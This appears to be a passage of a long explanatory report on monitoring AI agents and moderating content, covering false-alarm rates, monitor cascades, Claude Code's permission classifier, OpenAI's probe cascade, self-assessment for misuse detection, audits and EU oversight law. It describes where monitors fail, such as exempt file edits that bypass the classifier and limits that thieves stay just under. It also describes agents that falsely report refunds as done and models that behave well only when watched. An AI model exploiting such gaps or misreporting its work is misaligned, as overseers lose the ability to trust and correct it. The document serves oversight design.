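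However, weighting can't correct for a kind of violation that reviewers never see, because there are no reviewed cases to weight. An operator therefore needs some random reviews in its training data as well as in its measurements. Weighting also doesn't correct for reviewers who recognize violations more easily in one group. The policing model assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy may fail if that assumption is wrong.

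### Sorting false alarms out of the queue

Random samples show how many flags are false, but not which ones. In October 2026, Yan and colleagues proposed a way to rank flags by how likely they are to be false without labelling any of them. The method needs about 40 unflagged trajectories verified as safe, a pool of unlabelled flags, and access to the monitor's internal representations (the numbers it computes while reading a trajectory). An operator who rents a closed model through an interface may not have that access.

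The monitor accepted the safe examples and flagged the false alarms, so it probably represents these two kinds of safe trajectory differently. Ranking alarms by their resemblance to the safe examples may therefore work poorly. Yan and colleagues instead shift the representation of each safe example toward the boundary between accepted and flagged trajectories, if the shift is small enough to be credible. They then train a model to rank the safe examples above the alarms, with a smaller penalty for giving a high rank to an alarm that may be false.

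Models trained from different random starting points produce different orders, so the method takes the median rank from three of them and trains a single model to reproduce it. A final step adjusts the order using groups of similar trajectories.

In the four benchmark settings described earlier, 239 of 510 alarms were false. The table shows how many false alarms each method put in the first 5% of the queue (27 alarms).

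| Ranking method | False alarms among the first 27 |
|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 12.7 |
| Monitor's own score | 12 |
| A small language model that rereads each case | 18 |
| Yan and colleagues' method (average of three runs) | 22.7 |

The monitor's own score ranked no better than random order. The new method was clearly better at the top of the queue but much weaker over the whole queue, where a false alarm outranked a genuine alarm only about 62% of the time.

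On the larger benchmark, 16% of the 4,054 alarms were false. The 5% of alarms that the method ranked most likely to be false included 94 false alarms, about three times as many as a random 5% would. The other 110 or so were genuine, so an operator who automatically dismissed that 5% would have discarded more real violations than false alarms. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review, and leave the monitor's decisions in force.

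The method also hasn't been tested under conditions like those in the 100,000-case example, where 98% of flags are false. In that case, almost any ranking would put false alarms first, and finding the 2% of flags that are real would be hard. The method doesn't estimate the share of alarms that are false or check unflagged cases for missed violations, so an operator using it still needs both random samples.

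### Good scores and useless flags

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly, is a poor guide when violations are rare. If 0.1% of cases are violations, a monitor that flags 1% of cases at random is about 99% accurate.

Test sets made up mostly of violations are misleading too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports 97% to 99% precision for a detector of failed agent runs, but attributes the high figure to a test set in which 87% of the runs had failed.

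The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. But for the same reason, it can't show precision, the share of flags that are correct. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.88, and its precision ranged from 80% to 0.4% depending on how common attacks were.

AUROC also summarizes performance across every possible threshold, while an operator uses only one. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 will still flag 80% of cases if the operator sets the threshold low enough. A threshold can stop working when conditions change. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of the tools an agent had used, to imitate tools that their detector hadn't seen in training. Its AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.79, but at the same threshold the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19% to 66%.

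A monitor's flags can improve even when its AUROC falls. In one experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a change in training lowered a monitor's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false positives, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result was exploratory, and a version designed for a 5% limit did worse. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) sensibly recommends comparing models by applying the decision rule you use to held-out data, then counting the outcomes at your own base rate and weighting them by how much each kind of error matters to you.

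### Figures worth publishing

A company that publishes the following figures would let outsiders judge both its monitor and its reviewers.

| Figure | How to obtain it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Count all flags | How selective the monitor is |
| Lift, with its margin of error | Random samples of flagged and unflagged cases | How much a flag says about a case |
| Detection rate, with its margin of error | The same random samples | How many violations the monitor misses |
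| Share of flags reviewed | Count chosen and random reviews separately | How much depends on the reviewers' choice |
| Reviewer agreement | Two reviewers judge the same cases independently | How far to trust the verdicts |
| Sanction rate by group | Divide sanctions by the number of users in each group | Who bears the enforcement |

Reviewer agreement needs a correction for chance. Two reviewers who each call a random 2% of cases violations will agree on about 96% of cases, because both call nearly everything harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and uses the same scale as the Fleiss' kappa mentioned earlier. Singh and colleagues agreed on 91% of the Bluesky posts, with a kappa of 0.80.

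A company can calculate sanction rates by group without knowing whether any unreviewed case broke the rule. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about acceptance rates. A gap between groups doesn't prove unfairness, because one group may break the rule more often. The company can check this by reviewing a random sample from each group and comparing violation rates. Error rates calculated only from reviewed cases can't show whether the gap is unfair, since reviewers may have chosen cases differently in each group.

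Agarwal and colleagues note that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their accuracy but doesn't define the term. The Act also doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so outsiders have no fixed standard to check the reported figure against.

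## Monitors in stages, and ranking instead of flagging

An operator whose flags are mostly false can keep its monitor and add a second, more careful one that rereads only the flagged cases. People then review the cases that both monitors flagged. This cascade makes careful reading practical, but each stage misses some real violations.

### How rates combine across stages

A case reaches people only if every stage flags it, so the rates multiply:

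combined detection rate = d₁ × d₂

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here d₁ and f₁ are the first stage's detection and false-positive rates on all cases, and d₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on the cases the first stage flagged. Each further stage adds another factor. If both stages have a high detection rate and a small false-positive rate, the combined false-positive rate is tiny, while the combined detection rate is only somewhat lower than each stage's own.

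The example company could keep its broad monitor, which flags 95% of violations and 20% of harmless trajectories, and add a second stage that keeps 90% of the flagged violations and 2% of the flagged harmless trajectories.

| | Violations | Harmless | Precision | Violations found in 500 random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| After stage one | 950 | 199,800 | 0.47% | about 2 |
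| After stage two | 855 | 3,996 | 17.6% | about 88 |

If the second stage costs 50 times as much per trajectory as the first, the cascade costs 22% as much as running the second stage on everything.

The number of missed violations rises from 50 to 145. A third stage that kept 90% of the remaining violations would lower the combined detection rate to 77%. Later stages can't recover a violation that an earlier one cleared, so the first stage should have a low threshold. Flagging a fifth of all traffic does little harm at that point because software reads those flags. Misses accumulate in a cascade because every stage has to flag a case, whereas the ten independent detectors described earlier accumulated false positives because any one of them could flag a case.

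Operators can overestimate a second stage by testing it on ordinary traffic, because the harmless cases that reach it are the ones the first stage has already flagged as suspicious. A monitor that flags 2% of ordinary harmless trajectories might flag 20% of these, which would lower the precision in the table from 17.6% to 2.1%. In the extreme case, a second stage that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first adds nothing.

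### Claude Code's permission classifier

Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. They also let through edits inside the project folder, which users can review later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

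In stage one, a language model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word answer. If the answer is to block, the model rereads the same record in stage two and reasons about it before deciding. The two inputs are almost identical, so stage two can reuse most of the computation from stage one.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, confident explanations had the opposite effect and made checkers too suspicious, but leaving out the explanations would help there too.

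Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions. The last row of the table adds the precision calculated on the assumption that one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

| | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |
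| Precision at one dangerous action in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |

Stage two clears about 95% of the harmless actions that stage one flagged, along with about 11% of the dangerous ones. Adding it means Anthropic misses roughly one more dangerous action in ten, but each flag is about 16 times as likely to be right. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, however, only 2% of flags would be right even with both stages.

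The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Precision would barely change across that range, but the number of dangerous actions that got through would more than triple. (The 6.6% for stage one doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 52 cases, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.) The 52 cases were also all actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also find harder to catch.

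In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) and the agent overwrites the code's shared history, the classifier can mistake the request for permission. Another stage given the same record would probably make the same mistake. Asking the user would settle the question if the user read the prompt more carefully than most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers did.

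Giving a monitor more context seems to help it catch attacks. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

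Even at a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a harmless session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. Anthropic can accept this because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person, or ends the session if nobody is there. At Gusto, a company that uses the mode, about 10% of sessions contained a block.

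### Why another test found 81% misses

AmPermBench (2026), an independent benchmark, measured a miss rate of 81% for the same permission system. The two figures differ partly because AmPermBench uses deliberately ambiguous requests, which make the user's goal clear but don't specify which files or services the agent may touch or how much damage it may risk. These are questions about consent, which Anthropic had found to be the classifier's main weakness.

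The studies also define a dangerous action differently. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that somebody had objected to. AmPermBench counts any action outside a list of what the user had authorized as a violation, whether or not a real user would have minded.

AmPermBench counts every action that changed something, including edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. These edits made up more than a third of the 253 actions it scored. When the agents lacked the usual command for a job, they often edited a file directly, and the classifier didn't check the edit. But the exemption explains only part of the gap, because the classifier also missed about 70% of the violations that reached it and blocked about 32% of the authorized actions.

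Neither study measures the miss rate in everyday use. Few users always write requests as vague as AmPermBench's, and few have sessions in which somebody catches every dangerous action. AmPermBench does show why an operator has to count the cases that never enter the cascade, since the list of exempt actions is in effect a stage that clears everything on it. If a third of dangerous actions skip the classifier and it catches 83% of the rest, the overall detection rate is only 55%.

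### Probes and fast filters in production

As of October 2026, OpenAI's cascade for its own agents started with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes as it works. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe needs very little extra computation. The activity the probes flagged went to a language-model reviewer, along with a random 5% of the rest. Suspicious cases then went to an investigating agent, then to a further automated investigation, and finally to people.

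The random 5% sample catches few violations. If the probes flagged 80% of violations, the sample would add one percentage point. It is much more useful for estimating how many violations the probes miss, since each violation in it represents about 20 that they missed. The sample can also take up most of the reviewer's time. If the probes flagged 1% of activity, it would be nearly five times as large as the flagged set. That is practical when a model does the reading, but would be difficult if people did.

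OpenAI also ran recorded incidents through its monitoring system and reported that the system rated 79.6% of them urgent. It may have flagged the rest at a lower priority, but a busy team might open those cases late or never. Because recorded incidents have already been detected, the test can't measure how the system performs on misconduct that nobody has noticed.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that an earlier version of the system had produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity from tens of millions of trajectories. That is at most one alert per 10,000 trajectories, few enough for people to read them all. A flag rate that low allows a lift of 10,000 or more, but the count alone isn't enough to tell how many of the alerts were correct or how many violations the monitor missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents monitoring of internal use as one of several ways to measure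 how the company's models behave, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. The random sample matters more than the alerts for that purpose.

Companies use cascades for human conversations too. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash moderates millions of chat messages a day. DoorDash used to send every message to a language model, which was expensive. It now uses fast in-house models for obvious cases and a language model to score the unclear ones on several scales. Pereira reports fewer safety incidents and shorter delays. Staff can also test a new rule on past messages before turning it on, to check that it won't flag nearly everything and fill the queue.

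Auto mode also has a probe that scans web pages, files and other material for planted instructions before the agent reads them. The probe adds a warning to suspicious material but lets it through, so a false flag does little harm. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 attacks of this kind against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without the extra safeguards. The result is strong evidence of the models' own resistance, but it shows very little about how much the probe and the classifier add.

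### Ranking to fit the reviewers' time

With a threshold, the operator chooses a score, and the number of flagged cases depends on the traffic. With ranking, the operator chooses how many cases people will review, and they read that many from the top of the list. The queue then never outgrows the staff. If people can review a share r of all cases, the earlier formula for lift becomes

detection rate = lift × r,

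where the lift is that of the cases at the top of the list. At the example company, 500 reviews cover 0.05% of the 1,000,000 trajectories. To find 100 of the 1,000 violations, the top 500 would need a lift of 200.

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay useful when a change raises all of them. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tools' names, their detector flagged far more harmless sessions at the same threshold. A ranked queue would have stayed the same length, but more of its cases would have been harmless.

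The drawback of ranking is that people review the same number of cases on a quiet day as during an attack, so they read harmless cases on the quiet day and leave serious ones unopened during the attack. An operator can guard against this by adding a threshold so that the most serious violations always reach a reviewer. The operator also has to make scores comparable across rules. If one rule's scores run higher than another's for no good reason, its cases will fill the top of the list.

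*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the study of false success mentioned in the first section, tests ranking on customer-service agents. These agents sometimes tell customers that a refund has gone through when the database contains no such refund. The paper counts a trajectory as a false success if it fails the benchmark's check of the final database and its closing message matches one of a list of phrases, such as "has been processed". These labels matched a person's labels on 91.5% of 200 failed trajectories.

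The study's detector is a small trained model that uses words and pairs of words as input. If people review the 10% of trajectories it ranks highest, they find 72% of the false successes, and half of the trajectories they review are false successes. The best language-model judge finds only 13% of the false successes, with a precision of 58%.

Those figures aren't directly comparable, because they imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test cases and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect ranking could fit only 22% of the false successes into the top 10%, so the judge's 13% is better than it looks. But the high share of false successes also inflates the judge's precision. With the same error rates and a 7% share, only about 11% of its flags would be correct, compared with the detector's 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the detector's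 is still higher, at about 0.83 to the judge's 0.64.

The judges tended to accept a confident closing message. Giving them the full task specification, which even the agents hadn't seen, didn't help the best of them. The detector's average AUROC fell to 0.67 when the author trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A simpler version recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 after training on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field. The test cases left out failures that the agents had admitted, so the detector's precision may differ on live traffic, which includes them.

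The detector takes about a millisecond per trajectory and the judge takes four seconds, so the detector is a natural first stage. Adding the judge improves the ranking only slightly, raising AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855 when the two scores are averaged with most of the weight on the detector. Checking the database for the refund would be a much better second stage, because it would add evidence that isn't in the conversation. The study recommends such checks where the stakes are high. They work only for actions that leave a record, but many actions that agents claim to have taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file, do leave one.

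### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Anthropic uses priority scores to sort flagged conversations with Claude. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system gives the model a short instruction after each response to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should look, and it includes a one-sentence reason.

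The model has just processed the conversation, so it doesn't have to reread it to assess it. The assessment adds less than 2% to the computation, according to the Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026). Some separate safety models use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A conversation counts as harmful here if a stronger model with a detailed prompt flagged it, so the 78% is a rate of agreement with another monitor. A harmful conversation that both monitors overlook doesn't count as a miss, and a harmless one that both flag counts as a success. The two monitors are also related, because Claude learned to assess itself from examples provided by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. 凤凰网 points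 out that Claude will share that model's blind spots.

Some evidence suggests that the monitor learned more than a list of forbidden topics. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection in the missing category barely fell. Detection also improved with model size, rising from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest at the same false-positive rate.

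If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 78% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, 7% of its flags are correct. Anthropic looks at customers instead of single conversations, which raises the odds that a case sent for review involves real harm. Every night, its system groups the flags by organization, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team.

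Grouping flags by customer makes it easier to tell honest customers from harmful ones. Suppose an honest customer has 20 conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 1,000. A customer with 20 harmful conversations will almost certainly get at least three. Grouping led to one business customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC. Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

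But errors about the same customer are often correlated. A biologist who asks similar questions all day may get a false flag for each one and look like a persistent offender. Anthropic can reduce this problem for security testers by telling the model which targets a customer has permission to examine. Grouping also does little to catch someone who has one dangerous conversation and never returns.

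Self-assessment works much better for finding accounts than for blocking messages. When Anthropic tested it as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which messages it blocked and try different wording. In its current use, customers don't see the assessments, so they can't adjust to them or correct mistaken ones.

### A rule that nearly everyone breaks

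A cascade only removes false flags, so it can't shorten a queue of true ones. Under the example company's ban on commands outside the project folder, even perfect stages would each pass on the same 800,000 true flags, and the company would pay for several extra readings without shortening the queue.

People can review only 500 cases, so some stage has to drop 799,500 trajectories that did break the rule. If that stage ranks trajectories by severity, the severity score becomes the rule that the company enforces. For example, if the 500 highest scores all go to commands that could delete data, the company is in practice banning only those commands. Whoever wrote the scoring instructions, rather than the reviewers, then decides which violations matter, while users still see only the published ban.

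Ranking by severity also works only if the violations differ enough in severity. If most of the 800,000 violations are equally mundane, the order near the cutoff will depend on irrelevant details, such as the length of a trajectory or how an agent phrased a command. The company would be better off sampling those cases at random.

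## Rules, review and appeal that keep discretion in check

However good a monitor becomes, someone still decides which flagged cases to pursue. In his 1969 book *Discretionary Justice*, the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis considered how to prevent injustice when officials have such choices. He wanted to abolish discretion that officials don't need and to confine, structure and check the rest. Reiss (1970), in a review with the same title, identifies the main tool for each. Rules confine discretion by narrowing what officials may decide. Openness structures it by showing how they decide within those limits. Supervision and review check it by letting someone else correct the result.

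Davis wanted the right amount of each remedy, not the maximum. Reiss objected that Davis's book gave no way to find that amount and no before-and-after evidence that the remedies reduced injustice. Operators of monitors can gather such evidence more easily than most officials, because they can run an old policy and a new one on the same recorded trajectories.

### Narrower rules and smaller sanctions

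Take the vague ban from earlier on reading data that a task doesn't need. A company could replace it with three clauses that a reviewer can test against the log:

1. An agent must not open a file in a folder marked confidential unless the user's instructions name that folder.
2. An agent must not send a company file to an outside address that the user hasn't approved.
3. An agent must not use a password or access key that the user didn't supply for the task.

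| What the agent did | Old policy | New clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Listed a whole folder to find one file | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Read design notes that turned out to be irrelevant | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Opened a payroll file while fixing a web page | Flagged | Flagged (clause 1) |
| Sent an outside firm a customer list that the task called for, without asking | Not flagged | Flagged (clause 2) |
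| Finished a task with a password it found in an old file | Not flagged | Flagged (clause 3) |
| Read an employee's private letter in an unmarked folder | Flagged | Not flagged |

The new clauses catch two serious cases that the old policy allowed because the agent needed the data. They miss the private letter, which is a real loss, but the company can mark more folders as confidential when it finds such cases.

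Suppose the old policy flagged 400,000 of 1,000,000 trajectories, while the new clauses flag 2,000, 150 and 50, with no overlap. With 500 reviews a month, a flagged case's chance of review rises from 1 in 800 to nearly 1 in 4.

Clearer wording also makes those who apply a rule agree more often. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five open models whether chatbot responses complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

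He and colleagues then had a model rewrite five of the most disputed rules, and tested the results on 5,000 conversations with a single judge model that used 12 styles of interpretation. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Read literally, it prohibits even a soup recipe, because the recipe doesn't oppose any of them. Under the rewritten rule, responses must not "promote or condone" these things, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split. But the rewrite also removed the requirement to oppose them, and the researchers acknowledge that better agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

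A company can test its own clauses with a method from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. People read a set of difficult cases and decide whether the policy permits each one. If a share x of them say yes, the disagreement on that case is

4 × x × (1 − x),

which is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 when ten people split nine to one, and 1 when they split evenly. The average over all cases measures the policy's ambiguity. Simply asking a language model to rate how ambiguous a policy is worked badly on policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were.

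Adding rules can increase discretion. Reiss pointed out that detailed rules give officials more to choose from, and thirty clauses would create many more choices than three. For example, an agent that emails a payroll file to a stranger breaks two of the new clauses, so a reviewer can pick the one with the milder sanction.

Operators can also sort cases by severity. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring for riskier work, such as compliance checks on loan applications, and lighter monitoring for agents that summarize meeting notes. They say that engineering budgets currently drive these decisions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes matching the response to the level of confidence in the finding, starting with closer scrutiny and rising to restrictions and then sanctions.

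Small automatic responses leave reviewers less to decide. Under clause 1, software could refuse to open the file and tell the agent to ask the user. Losing access for one hour after every violation has the same average effect as a 1 in 800 chance of losing it for 800 hours, but the rare heavy sanction falls on one violator and spares the other 799. Small sanctions also make false flags less harmful, though not harmless. Someone whose legitimate work sets off the same clause every day still needs a person to look at the case.

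### A published order for choosing cases

The company can write down in advance how it will spend its 500 monthly reviews:

| Cases | Reviews | Chance of review |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses 2 and 3 | 200 | 100% |
| Clause 1, drawn at random | 250 | 12.5% |
| Unflagged trajectories, drawn at random | 50 | about 1 in 20,000 |

Software draws the cases and records each draw, so an auditor can confirm that nobody interfered. The unflagged cases show what the clauses miss, such as the private letter.

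Davis opposed selective enforcement because "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". Reiss replied that agencies with scarce resources always enforce selectively, and that even the US tax authority, which Davis admired, chose returns to audit by a computerized random process. He doubted that random selection was enough to make enforcement just. Random selection gives violators the same chance of review and prevents reviewers from targeting people they dislike, though outcomes still differ because seven in eight flags under clause 1 go unreviewed.

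### When random audits deter better

Random selection can also prevent violations. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited time chooses whom to check while others decide whether to break a rule. Someone who cares only about money complies if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the violation × penalty > gain from the violation.

Suppose a company has 1,000 business customers and time for 100 audits a month. If a customer has committed a violation, an audit finds it 80% of the time. A violation earns the customer $50, and getting caught costs them $1,000.

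| Audit plan | Expected penalty for a violation | Customers with a reason to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random audits | $80 for everyone | 1,000 |
| 100 audits among the 200 most suspicious customers | $400 for those 200, nothing for the rest | 200 |
| 70 random audits, then 30 among the 200 | About $176 for those 200, $56 for the rest | 1,000 |

Random audits deter violations better when customers can work out who attracts suspicion or learn to avoid looking suspicious. Audits targeted at suspicious-looking customers find more violations when customers can't adapt or don't try to, as with honest mistakes. Combining the two gives much of both benefits.

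Random audits fail if they are spread too thinly. If a violation earned $200, an expected penalty of $80 would deter nobody. The company would do better to pick 390 customers at random, tell them they were picked, and use all 100 audits on them, which would raise their expected penalty to about $205. Audits also fail if reviewers miss violations. If reviewers recognized only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected penalty from 100 random audits would be $13.60. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives audit policies for agents who adapt, lists unreliable verification as an open problem.

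*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of an organization's 20 controls and finds 80% of the faults in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three, but the second figure holds only if the auditor draws a new set of controls each time. An auditor who always inspects the same eight will never find a fault in the other 12, and the organization will soon learn which controls it can neglect.

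Inspectors respond to incentives too. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyze a game between an AI model that may misbehave and an auditor that may check it. In the simplest version, neither side gains by changing its behavior when

audit rate = gain from misbehaving ÷ penalty,

compliance rate = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false accusation).

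With a gain of $50 and a penalty of $1,000, the auditor checks 5% of cases. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate to 2.5% and leaves compliance unchanged, because the stronger deterrent lets the auditor check less. The players don't reliably settle at this point, so the formulas show a risk but can't reliably predict the outcome. A fixed review budget prevents this reduction in checking, because reviewers open 500 cases even in months when they find little.

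Audits can deter the people who deploy an agent, but they affect the agent itself only if its training uses the results. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends random audits partly so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

### What to publish when people can exploit it

If a company announces that it flags any agent that copies ten confidential files in an hour, a data thief will copy nine. Staying just under a limit is less of a problem when the limit marks the point where harm begins. For example, a driver who stays just under a sensible speed limit is driving as lawmakers intended. But the file limit is only a rough sign of harm, and a thief who copies nine files an hour takes 216 a day.

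The company can add a weekly limit and randomly audit some accounts that stay below both limits. Announcing the audits does little to weaken them, because customers who know that 7% of them will be audited still don't know which ones. The company can also publish its rules, sanctions and order of priority while keeping the monitor's exact score threshold private. An outside auditor should then see the threshold and a dated record of changes to it. Otherwise, the company could quietly relax it for a favored customer.

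The EU's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach. Under the text adopted by the Council of the European Union, companies must explain their moderation rules and tools in plain language, including their use of algorithms and human review. Neither this duty nor the accuracy-reporting requirement discussed earlier includes a numerical threshold.

### Checking the reviewers

A supervisor needs a record of the reasons for opening a case, the verdict, the clause that applied and the evidence for the verdict. A flagging tool may not supply this. OpenAI warns that its alerts about agents don't provide a complete audit history, so developers have to keep their own.

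A second reviewer should judge the case without seeing the first verdict. If each reviewer misses 20% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. In practice they will often overlook the same things, because they have the same training and read the same log. Davis thought groups decide better because members check each other's weaknesses, but Reiss knew of no research that confirmed this. A company could use second reviewers for every severe sanction and for a random tenth of other decisions. That tenth should include dismissed cases, since users won't complain about undeserved leniency.

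A company can measure what reviewers miss by planting test cases whose correct answers it already knows. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted violations, their true detection rate is probably between 59% and 87%. Test cases can also reveal unequal treatment. The company could write 100 conversations in both English and Portuguese and send each version to the reviewers for that language. If the reviewers suspend 60 of the English-language users and 40 of the Portuguese-language ones, the two groups of reviewers are almost certainly applying different standards.

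To test how reviewers choose which flags to open, the company has to plant test cases among the unopened ones. It could add 100 violations from invented free accounts and 100 equally serious ones from invented large customers, then count how many of each the reviewers open. The test cases have to look real, and they should not lead to sanctions against any real user.

Appeals bring in the person with the strongest reason to find a mistake. But they are a weak check on selective enforcement, because users can't see how the company treated others who did the same thing. Reiss similarly noted that civil rights agencies often find it easier to show that an employer discriminates against a group than to prove what happened to one person. An appeals body should therefore have access to the company's sanction rates by group.

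### Reasons, complaints and oversight in European law

Some of these checks are legal duties in the EU. The Digital Services Act has applied to all online intermediaries since February 17, 2024, according to European Sources Online. The AI Act's rules on human oversight don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Give users reasons for restrictions | Services that store users' content | February 17, 2024 |
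| Hear complaints and file the reasons publicly | Online platforms, except small ones | February 17, 2024 |
| Make human oversight possible | High-risk AI for uses listed in the AI Act | December 2, 2027 |
| Make human oversight possible | High-risk AI covered by EU product-safety laws | August 2, 2028 |

A platform's statement of reasons for a restriction must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the company relied on, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. Platforms must also send every statement to a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission counted about 3.8 billion statements over 180 days, or roughly 21 million a day. Researchers can look for patterns in them, but the database covers only restrictions, so it has no entry when a reviewer decides to leave a flagged post alone.

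The complaint rules partly fill this gap. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and so do people who reported a post that the platform left up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and these decisions can't be made by automation alone. Users can then go to an outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

These duties protect users whose content or accounts a company restricts. A company that stops one of its own agents doesn't owe anyone a statement of reasons under the Act.

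The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

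Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may review and no minimum detection rate. Anthropic's testers could reject a dangerous command, but most approved it. Older high-risk systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

### Letting an AI make the final decision

A company could also let a language model make the final decision. The model could read all 200,750 of the broad monitor's flags instead of 500 without tiring, so no violator would escape because the staff ran out of time.

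But two models can apply the same rule differently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual models were reasonably consistent but disagreed substantially with one another. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which different judges applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time, and at that rate switching models would change about one verdict in four.

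Whoever writes the instructions has even more influence. The five models He and colleagues tested tended to apply rules broadly unless told otherwise, so adding one sentence asking for a narrow reading could keep many users from being flagged. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025) found that models consider a rule's wording and purpose much as people do, but that supposedly irrelevant changes to the prompt also shifted their judgments. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" mean different things in different political traditions, so a model that applies such a term has to adopt one of those meanings, even if whoever wrote the instructions never chose one.

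People also choose the threshold and decide which violations to overlook when 800,000 trajectories break a rule. The model will penalize every violation, however many there are, unless someone instructs it not to.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that this is still progress, because people can inspect and test written instructions but not a reviewer's hunch. An auditor can run the instructions on 1,000 old cases, change the users' names or languages, and see which verdicts change. The company can also test a new version before using it.

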